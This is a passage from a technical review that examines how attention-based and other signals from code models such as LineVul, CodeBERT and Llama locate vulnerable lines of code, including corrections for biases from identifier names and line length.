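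Saad and Sharma tested the correction on CodeBERT with 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. The start and end markers received the most attention on average, but contributed less than identifiers once vector length was taken into account. In the BERT model that Sharma and Fard had trained on Java, these markers did not receive the most attention. Saad and Sharma also calculated what share of the high scores linked two tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. The table gives the best head in some layers for Python.

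| Layer | Plain weights | Weights × vector length |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

In the first layer, which LineVul's scoring code uses, agreement was 2.6 times as high with the correction. (For layer 10, the paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures.) But the comparison may be unfair, because it counts only scores above 0.3, and Saad and Sharma rescaled the corrected scores to run from 0 to 1. The two methods may therefore have selected very different numbers of links, and a method that selects fewer can look more precise. Like the study by Wan and colleagues, this one doesn't measure how many syntactic relations the scores miss. It also doesn't test whether the corrected scores find defects.

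### Following influence through the layers

In later layers, attention falls on vectors that already mix information from many tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace these mixtures back to the input. They average each layer's attention matrix W over its heads, combine it with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and multiply the results:

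A⁽ˡ⁾ = 0.5 W⁽ˡ⁾ + 0.5 I

rollout = A⁽ᴸ⁾ × … × A⁽²⁾ × A⁽¹⁾

For example, suppose that in layer 1 the token `buf` attends only to `strcpy` and the start marker attends only to itself. In layer 2, the start marker attends only to `buf`, so the layer 2 weights alone give `buf` a score of 100%. Rollout gives 50% to the marker, 25% to `buf` and 25% to `strcpy`, which influenced the marker only through `buf`.

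Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for unknown words and measured how much the prediction changed. The rank correlation between this effect and the start marker's attention in the last layer was 0.29, and rollout raised it to 0.71. But the correlation for the start marker's attention in the first layer was already 0.69 without rollout. In DistilBERT, a larger model that they tested on film reviews, rollout raised the correlation with gradients only from 0.09 to 0.13.

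Rollout is a simplification that gives the residual connection the same share in every layer and ignores the value vectors. According to *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), rollout's results describe how attention spreads, not exactly how the model's internal vectors change. Rollout also doesn't depend on the model's answer, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out. In a vulnerability detector, a token that counted towards "safe" could therefore score as high as one that counted towards "vulnerable".

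On decoders, early tokens have an advantage that rollout carries through every layer, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for it before applying rollout. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a decoder that answers questions about a text. Rollout reached an average precision of 23 at finding the relevant passage, compared with 74 for the paper's own method, which changes the attention and measures the effect on the output. There seems to be no published test of rollout on defective lines.

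AttnLRP, which passes shares of the model's output back to the tokens, does take the model's answer into account. It starts from the score for one answer, such as "vulnerable". As *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) explains, the total stays the same from layer to layer:

Σⱼ Rⱼ (layer l) = Σₖ Rₖ (layer l + 1)

For instance, if the score for "vulnerable" is 6, three tokens might receive 5, 2 and −1, where the −1 means that token counted against the answer. The method also covers the parts of the network outside attention, although *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks.

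AttnLRP is the only correction of this kind that has been tested directly on defective lines. Pintore and colleagues found that it usually matched the marked lines less well than first-layer attention did. The results were very similar when they repeated the calculation with absolute values, which stopped negative shares from cancelling positive ones on the same line.

Better tracing also can't remove the effect of a name like `StackOverflow` if the detector really relies on it.

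### Subtracting a baseline

Some tokens receive a lot of attention whatever the model's task is. One way to remove this background is to measure attention twice, with and without a real task, and subtract. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, did this to sort search results. They gave a language model a set of documents followed by a query, and scored each document token by the attention it received from the query:

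score(j) = (1/|Q|) Σ aₖⱼ

The sum runs over all layers, heads and query tokens k, and |Q| is the number of tokens in the query. They then replaced the query with "N/A", recalculated the scores, and subtracted these new scores from the originals. After dropping tokens with unusually low results, they added up the rest for each document.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the subtraction raised average ranking quality on two ordinary search datasets from 50.0 to 57.1 out of 100. (The paper's text gives the gain as 9.3 points, which is the gain on one of the two datasets.) On two datasets that require combining several documents, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 58% to 64%. The "N/A" scores were high for titles, names of people and places, punctuation, and documents at the start or end of the input. These biases resemble those of attention in code.

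Chen and colleagues' method removes the advantage of longer documents by subtracting the score each document gets without the real question. They attribute this to each query token's weights adding up to one, but if attention were spread evenly across tokens, a 200-token document would still receive twice as much as a 100-token one. With the subtraction, a 40-token line of code that scores 480 both with and without the real question has a corrected score of zero. An 8-token line that scores 96 without the question and 120 with it has a corrected score of 24, so it ranks higher.

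There seems to be no published test of this method on code. A researcher could try it by giving a model a function followed by a question about vulnerabilities, then the same function followed by "N/A". LineVul does not accept questions, so it would need a different baseline, such as the attention of CodeBERT before fine-tuning. In the first layer, this baseline might leave little but noise, since the results of Imgrund and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning hardly changes that layer.

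Another possible baseline is each token's average score over a large body of code, which DietCode treats as a measure of importance. If `memcpy` averages 25 and scores 26 in a particular function, its corrected score is 1. Subtracting the average would remove most of a common name's fixed effect in the first layer, but it would also remove any useful information that `memcpy` is risky. It wouldn't work for a name that occurs in only one project, because such a name has no reliable average.

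Subtraction also can't remove a bias that appears only under the real task. If `StackOverflow` gets no special attention when the query is "N/A" but a lot when the query is about vulnerabilities, the corrected score keeps the whole spurious peak.

SPLASH applies the same idea to probabilities. An unusual name is hard to copy under either instruction, so subtracting the two results cancels much of its effect. An alarming name could still lower the probability of copying more in the security review. Rahman and colleagues tested SPLASH on 4,091 insecure programs, mostly in Python, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for the review. SPLASH ranked the vulnerable statement first in 58% of them, compared with 9% for a random ranking. In programs with more than 35 statements, the figures were 29% and 3%.

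These labels depend on static analysers, which often overlook missing checks. But SPLASH also did well on 808 pairs of programs in which the secure version shows what should change. It ranked a changed line first in 77% of them, compared with 27% for a random ranking. On a smaller sample of generated programs, SPLASH scored 54%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70% when simply asked to name the vulnerable lines.

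Baseline subtraction can therefore be part of a method that locates insecure code well. It is unclear how much the subtraction contributed, because Rahman and colleagues give no localisation results for the security review alone. They also don't compare their ranking with one by statement length, although their statement scores are sums and so may depend on length.

### LeanCode and the context of a token

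Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *LEANCODE*, object to DietCode's use of one average score for a token wherever it occurs. Like DietCode, their tool, LeanCode, shortens code before a model reads it. They found that the same token could receive very different amounts of attention in CodeBERT depending on where it occurred. Scores tended to be high in method signatures, function calls and `return` statements, and low in conditions.

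LeanCode therefore keeps a separate average for each kind of statement:

μ(t, c) = total score of token t in statements of kind c / number of times t occurs in them

The 21 kinds include signatures, loops and `if` conditions. A variable name can have a high score in a signature and a low one in a condition. Each score is still an average, so two `if` conditions with the same tokens get the same scores. Using the actual attention in each function would be more precise but would require running the model on the full code, which LeanCode is meant to avoid.

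LeanCode also counts attention more selectively than DietCode, which counts the attention a token receives from all tokens. When the task is to match code with a description, LeanCode counts only the attention from the start marker in the last layer, because the classifier uses only that marker's final vector. When the task is to write a description, LeanCode counts the attention from the generated words to the code.

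Wang, Ding and colleagues trained CodeBERT and CodeT5 on full Java methods and tested them on shortened ones. They measured search by mean reciprocal rank and descriptions by BLEU, which measures their overlap with human-written text. The table gives the results with half of the tokens removed. SlimCode removes tokens by fixed rules and doesn't use attention.

| Input | Search, CodeBERT | Search, CodeT5 | Description, CodeBERT | Description, CodeT5 |
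|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code | 0.73 | 0.75 | 18.3 | 20.6 |
| LeanCode | 0.69 | 0.71 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| SlimCode | 0.59 | 0.64 | 15.3 | 14.5 |
| DietCode | 0.43 | 0.56 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

LeanCode's lead over SlimCode's fixed rules depends on how much code the tools remove. In the CodeBERT search test, SlimCode did slightly better when each tool removed 10% or 20% of the tokens. DietCode looks much worse here than in its own evaluation, where Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on the shortened code.

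The results support LeanCode as a whole, but don't show how much the context contributed, because LeanCode differs from DietCode in the source of the attention, the layer and the way it removes tokens, as well as in the averages. Wang, Ding and colleagues also gave GPT-4o code that LeanCode had shortened using CodeT5's attention. With half of the tokens removed, GPT-4o's precision in matching code to descriptions was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for SlimCode, 0.78 for DietCode and 0.82 for full code. The test had only 400 pairs, so these differences could be due to chance.

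For LineVul, the most useful part of LeanCode may be the attention from the start marker, since LineVul's classifier reads that marker. But in the last layer this attention still falls on positions that mix information from several tokens, and adding it up over each line would still favour long lines.

It could also increase the influence of names. In the search task, tokens in method signatures received more than eight times as much attention from the start marker as tokens in `return` statements, which ranked second. A signature contains the method's name, which helps match code with a description but is rarely where a vulnerability lies. A vulnerability detector might distribute its attention differently, but Wang, Ding and colleagues didn't test one.

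### Which corrections address names, and which address length?

| Correction | Effect of names | Effect of line length | Tested on defective lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Remains | Removed on average, but favours very short lines | No known test |
| Maximum or top-k mean | Can increase | Reduced | No known test |
| Residual divided by √m | Remains | Mostly removed | No known test |
| Averaging the pieces of a name | Only the effect of splitting is removed | Reduced on lines with long names | No known test |
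| Weighting by value vectors | May increase for rare names | Remains | No, only on syntax |
| Rollout | Remains | Remains | No known test |
| AttnLRP | Remains if the model relied on the name | Reduced if positive and negative shares cancel | Yes, usually worse than first-layer attention |
| Subtracting an empty task | Removed if the same under both tasks | Mostly removed | Not with attention; SPLASH does well with probabilities |
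| Subtracting a token's usual score | Mostly removed for common names | Mostly removed | No known test |
| LeanCode's scores | May increase in signatures | Remains if a tool adds them up | No, only on search and description |

Capping scores, as Wang, Yang and colleagues did in their fuzzer, limits both kinds of peak but also reduces real differences between the highest-scoring blocks. Canonical renaming acts on names more directly than any correction in the table, but it changes the model's input and does not rename library functions such as `memcpy`.

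Length corrections would be the easiest to test because they need only the token scores that LineVul already calculates. A researcher could compute them all from a single run on BigVul and compare each with a ranking by token count. Testing corrections for names requires changing the names, because a better ranking of marked lines wouldn't show that a name had lost its influence.

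## Do trained attention and other signals locate defects better?

Rescaling a detector's attention scores can't add information that the scores lack. Researchers have also tried changing the training, the question they ask the model, or the signal they read from it. The models range from CodeBERT to open language models with 13 billion parameters.

### Training attention to favour certain tokens

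In *Beyond Self-learned Attention*, Gesi and Ahmed (2024) trained CodeBERT to give more attention to selected kinds of token. They had first examined a version of CodeBERT trained to fill in missing tokens in Java code. Identifiers, operators and method signatures received more attention when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. Accuracy was 85% when signatures received a lot of attention and 75% when they received little. This is only a correlation, and signatures may attract less attention in inputs that are harder for other reasons.

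Their method, SyntaGuid, adds a penalty during training. Each guided attention head has a target matrix P, with a 1 in every column that belongs to a chosen kind of token and a 0 everywhere else. The penalty is the distance between the head's attention matrix H and this target:

penalty = √( Σᵢⱼ (Hᵢⱼ − Pᵢⱼ)² )

total loss = task loss + α × (sum of the penalties of all guided heads)

Seven of the targets cover token types, such as identifiers, keywords and operators. Three others cover method signatures, `if`-`else` statements and `return` statements. The factor α falls steadily to zero during training, so the last steps train the model only on the task.

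No head can match a target with several 1s in each row, because each row of its attention weights must add up to one. The line `sum = num1 + num2;` has eight tokens, including the start and end markers, and three of them are identifiers. The penalty for the identifier target is smallest when each token gives a third of its attention to each identifier. Every identifier then receives 8/3 in total, or about 2.67, regardless of its spelling, and all other tokens receive nothing.

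If a tool added up this head's attention by line, it would just be counting identifier tokens. Lines with many names would rank first, and an alarming name would count no more than a neutral one with the same number of tokens. Real heads are probably much less extreme, because the penalty fades and the task loss also shapes them.

The table compares ordinary training with two kinds of guidance. The generic patterns come from earlier work on English and direct attention to markers and neighbouring tokens.

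| Task | Measure | No guidance | Generic patterns | Syntax patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing Java token | Accuracy | 64.6% | 65.0% | 67.8% |
| Recognise duplicated code | F1 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Translate Java into C# | Exact matches | 59.0% | 60.2% | 61.9% |

Syntax patterns helped in all three tasks, though generic patterns did almost as well at recognising duplicated code. Gesi and Ahmed report that guidance fixed 28.3% of the wrong predictions in that task. This figure seems to come from precision alone, which rose from 0.947 to 0.962. The share of false matches among the reported duplicates therefore fell from 5.3% to 3.8%, a drop of 28.3%.

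None of the three tasks involves locating defects, and the penalty does not depend on whether code is defective. The method could even make a tool's line scores worse, because it directs some attention heads towards identifiers and signatures whether or not they are related to a bug.

### The Bug Attention Probe

Stein, Wayne and colleagues (2025), in *Where's the Bug?*, trained a new attention layer to recognise buggy code. They ran each piece of code through Llama-3.2-11B, an open language model, and took each token's vector from one layer. They fed these vectors to the Bug Attention Probe, a single transformer layer with 32 heads and a small classifier, and kept Llama's own parameters frozen. The probe learned only from labels that marked each piece of code as buggy or not, so, like LineVul, it got no information about which lines contained the bugs.

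The classifier reads only the probe's output for the last token. The score of token j is therefore the attention that the last token gives to it, averaged over the heads:

score(j) = (1/32) Σₕ aₕ(last → j)

Stein and colleagues add up these scores on each line and rank the lines by their totals.

This design avoids several problems with LineVul's scores. Only one layer of attention lies between the scores and the classifier. The probe uses a single row of attention, so it ignores attention that other tokens give and removes the advantage that early tokens have in a decoder's column sums. Because Llama's vectors contain context, the probe can also distinguish two uses of the same name. But Llama is a decoder, so its vectors contain only earlier context. At the line `free(p)`, they can't reflect a later use of `p`.

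Stein and colleagues tested the probe on eight datasets of Python, Java and C code. Three contain syntax errors, such as a missing semicolon. The others contain bugs from real projects and artificial security flaws. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of buggy examples in which the highest-ranked line was buggy, averaged over the datasets in each group.

| Method | Syntax errors | Other bugs | All eight datasets |
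|---|---|---|---|
| Bug Attention Probe | 54.1% | 23.5% | 35.0% |
| GridLoc, a probe with a recurrent network | 34.5% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| WELL, attention in CodeBERT's last layer | 41.2% | 11.4% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o, asked to name the buggy lines | 27.9% | 12.3% | 18.1% |
| Random ranking | 9.1% | 8.4% | 8.7% |

WELL is the closest of these methods to LineVul. It trains CodeBERT to recognise buggy code, then uses the model's attention to locate the bugs. The probe did much better than WELL on average, but on artificial flaws in Java it scored only 9.6%, compared with 21.6% for WELL.

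Stein and colleagues report a 34.6% gain for the probe over the best other method, though the gain calculated from the averages is 32%. Most of this gain comes from syntax errors, which a compiler would report anyway. On the other bugs, the probe was only slightly better than GridLoc. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so we can infer little from its result about how well current models would do.

The probe also did less well on new bugs. After training on an older version of Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, it ranked a buggy line first for 24.6% of 437 newer bugs, compared with 16.6% for a random ranking. It ranked a buggy line in the top five for 58.3%, compared with 51.2% for a random ranking. On pieces of code with 60 lines or more, all methods were close to chance.

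Line length could explain part of the probe's success, because its line scores are sums, which can favor longer lines. Stein and colleagues don't compare the probe with a ranking by token count. They renamed variables and functions only in the artificial programs, where the original names gave away the flaws, so names could have influenced the results on the other six datasets. They also don't report results for the artificial programs with the original names.

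### Asking about one line at a time

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, use the change in a line's attention when the prompt draws attention to it. Their tool, LOVA, works with language models that follow instructions, mainly Llama-3.1-8B:

1. Number the lines of the program and ask the model to find vulnerabilities. Record the attention from the last token of the prompt to each line, adding up the heads but keeping the layers separate.
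2. Repeat the request with an added instruction to pay attention to line 1, then line 2, and so on.
3. For each line, subtract the attention in step 1 from the attention in step 2. Keep the changes for that line and for the instructions.
4. Give these changes to a small recurrent network, which estimates the probability that each line is vulnerable.

Analyzing a 60-line function takes 61 runs of the language model. The recurrent network also has to be trained on programs whose vulnerable lines are marked, while LineVul and the Bug Attention Probe don't need those line labels.

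This can cancel the fixed effects of names and length, just as subtracting the attention for an empty task can. The table gives an invented example for one layer.

| Line | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that highlights the line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, harmless logging call | 8.0% | 9.0% | +1.0 points |
| `strcpy(buf, name);` | 1.5% | 4.0% | +2.5 points |

The logging call has more attention under both prompts, but the `strcpy` line gains more.

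However, this only works if the fixed effects add the same amount under both prompts, and the softmax tends to multiply instead. If highlighting raises the scaled dot products of a line's tokens by δ, it multiplies their weights by about e^δ, as long as the line has a small share of the total. The change is then

change ≈ (e^δ − 1) × attention under the ordinary prompt

If highlighting doubled the attention to both lines in the example, the logging call would gain 8 points and the `strcpy` line only 1.5. Any extra attention a line gets because of its names or length would therefore also inflate its measured increase. Dividing the attention with highlighting by the attention without it would cancel these effects better than subtracting the two.

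Li and colleagues didn't test whether subtraction removes the effects of names or line length. They compared LOVA with three variants. One highlighted lines with inserted marks, another condensed the attention differently, and the third used a network that processes each line separately. All three had lower F1 scores than the full version. But no variant used the attention from the ordinary prompt alone, and none of the tests changed names or controlled for line length. The recurrent network might also learn to use any trace of line length that remains after subtraction.

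LOVA's best-known result is a 5.3-fold gain in F1 score over prompting the same Llama model to reason step by step and name the vulnerable lines. The test used C files from CVEFixes, a collection of publicly listed vulnerabilities and their fixes. The table also includes other prompting methods, such as Mixture-of-Agents and rStar, which generate several answers and have the model evaluate them.

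| Method | F1, BigVul | F1, CVEFixes C files |
|---|---|---|
| LOVA | 19.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct question | 13.1% | 4.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 9.0% | 2.9% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| rStar | 13.7% | 6.0% |

LOVA's gain over the best prompting method is 2.6-fold on CVEFixes and 1.4-fold on BigVul. LOVA was trained on marked lines and the prompting methods were not, so some of the gain may come from this training rather than from attention. The 2026 journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* by Li, Li and colleagues, also reports the 5.3-fold gain.

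Li and colleagues don't compare LOVA with LineVul. On their sample of 1,000 BigVul functions, LOVA ranked a vulnerable line first in 24.5% of functions, barely more than the 23.0% for step-by-step reasoning. In tests by Imgrund and colleagues, LineVul ranked a vulnerable line first in 40% of BigVul functions. This doesn't show that LineVul is better, because the functions in the two samples may differ in length and in the number of marked lines. But there is no sign that LOVA, which outperformed prompting, also outperforms LineVul.

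### Writing out the vulnerable lines

A model can also learn to output the vulnerable lines directly. *LocVul* (Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, 2026) first uses CodeBERT to predict which functions are vulnerable. It then passes those functions to CodeT5, a 223-million-parameter model that the researchers trained to output the vulnerable lines. If CodeT5 outputs a line that isn't in the function, LocVul replaces it with the most similar line that is. LocVul ranks the resulting lines first, followed by the rest of the function in its original order.

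Kalouptsoglou and colleagues compared LocVul with their own version of LineVul's attention ranking on BigVul. Both methods used the same CodeBERT classifier, and the results are averages of ten repetitions.

| Measure | LocVul | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Top-10 accuracy | 82.8% | 71.4% |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the first marked line | 0.794 | 0.436 |
| Median initial false alarms | 0 | 2 |
| Marked lines found in the first 1% of all lines | 29.8% | 28.6% |
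| Share of all lines inspected to find 20% of marked lines | 0.57% | 0.61% |

Attention's top-10 accuracy was higher here than the 65% reported in the original LineVul paper. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to removing vulnerable functions whose lines were incompletely marked.

LocVul ranked the lines within a function much better than attention did, but it was only slightly better on the last two measures, which cover the whole test set. That small advantage depends on replacing invented lines. Without this step, LocVul found 25.4% of the marked lines in the first 1%, fewer than attention did.

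Long lines have no direct advantage here, because LocVul doesn't add up token scores. Names could still affect the result, since CodeT5 can learn that certain names often occur on marked lines. The model may also have memorised some answers. It wrote out exactly the marked lines for about 60% of the vulnerable functions, a high share for such a difficult task. BigVul contains duplicate functions, and a random split can put copies of the same function in both the training and test sets. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues didn't test LocVul on renamed code, new projects or a second dataset.

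### Measuring how predictable a line is

ANVIL, the detector by Wang, Liu and colleagues, uses a model's predictions instead of its attention. It removes one line at a time and has CodeLlama-13B fill the gap from the surrounding code. Most of CodeLlama's training code has no vulnerability, so a vulnerable line should be harder to reconstruct than a normal one. ANVIL needs no training on vulnerability labels, but Wang, Liu and colleagues used the vulnerabilities in Magma to choose its settings.

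A line's score combines four measures:

- the average loss, which is high if the model gave the original tokens a low probability
- whether the model's line differs from the original
- how the probability is spread over the ten most likely first tokens
- the number of nodes in the line's syntax tree, a measure of complexity

They compared ANVIL with LineVul on PrimeVul, leaving out all projects in LineVul's training data. The test set had 273 vulnerable functions.

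| Measure | ANVIL | LineVul |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 11.7% | 4.0% |
| Top-3 accuracy | 31.3% | 17.0% |
| Top-5 accuracy | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| ROC-AUC | 61.8% | 49.6% |

ROC-AUC is the chance that a vulnerable line scores higher than a harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The top-k figures are a fairer comparison for LineVul, because ROC-AUC compares lines from different functions and attention scores only rank tokens within one input.

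Even these figures need an adjustment, because LineVul ranked only the part of each function that fits into 512 tokens, about 25 lines on average. A random ranking of 25 lines would have a top-5 accuracy of 20% with one marked line and 37% with two, so LineVul's 30% may be no better than chance. ANVIL ranked whole functions, which averaged about 127 lines, with three or four of them marked. If every function were this long, a random ranking would score 11% to 15%, far below ANVIL's 41.4%. Variation in length would raise the chance level, but probably not enough to close the gap.

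CodeLlama's training data may have included some of the PrimeVul code. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore also tested ANVIL on 100 vulnerabilities published after CodeLlama's training ended. Its top-1 accuracy on these was 16.4%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

ANVIL's score favours long lines because they tend to have larger syntax trees and are harder to reproduce exactly. If the model got each token right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce 66% of 8-token lines but only 13% of 40-token lines. The average loss doesn't have this problem, because it divides by the number of tokens. A version with only one of the four measures, apparently the average loss, still had a top-1 accuracy of 11.3% and a top-5 accuracy of 39.1%. Length is therefore probably not the main reason for ANVIL's success, although ranking lines by token count would test this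 more directly.

Names are a bigger concern because an unusual name is hard to predict even on a harmless line, especially if it occurs nowhere else in the surrounding code. Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that in declarations the model often spreads its probability over many possible names, and their third measure lowers the scores of such lines. They didn't test how much renaming changes the ranking.

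They also used ANVIL to choose starting inputs for three fuzzers, keeping only inputs that ran at least one of the 10% most anomalous lines. In 24 hours, the fuzzers found 39.6 bugs on average instead of 36.2. As with the attention-guided fuzzer, the experiment had no control with random or length-based selection.

### Can a model contain information that its attention doesn't show?

LocVul's results can't answer this question because LocVul used marked lines to train CodeT5 to find vulnerabilities. ANVIL is better evidence, since CodeLlama was trained only to predict code and its prediction errors still help locate vulnerabilities. But ANVIL and LineVul use very different models, so comparing them doesn't show how well CodeLlama's own attention would have located the vulnerabilities.

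Stein and colleagues also applied WELL, which reads last-layer attention, to Llama-3.2-11B. WELL's top-1 accuracy was 6.7%, below the 8.7% of a random ranking, because it almost always chose the first line, where decoders often have an attention sink. The Bug Attention Probe scored 35.0% with vectors from the same model, so these vectors contained information about bugs that wasn't apparent from the model's own attention.

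Some of that success might come from the probe itself, because it is a whole transformer layer and can learn a lot about code during training. But Stein and colleagues also tested a much simpler probe, which applies the same weighted sum to each token's vector. It scored 20.2%, more than twice the chance level, and it could hardly have learned to analyse code by itself. A further control would be to train the Bug Attention Probe on Llama's input vectors, before the first layer. These vectors contain no context, so the result would show how much the probe can achieve from the spelling of tokens alone.

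LineVul may therefore have learned something about where defects are, even though its attention ranks them poorly. A researcher could test this by training the same kind of probe on the vectors in LineVul's last layer and comparing the probe's ranking with rankings by attention and by token count on the same functions. Repeating the test with renamed identifiers would show whether the probe had found the defects or only the names that tend to accompany them.
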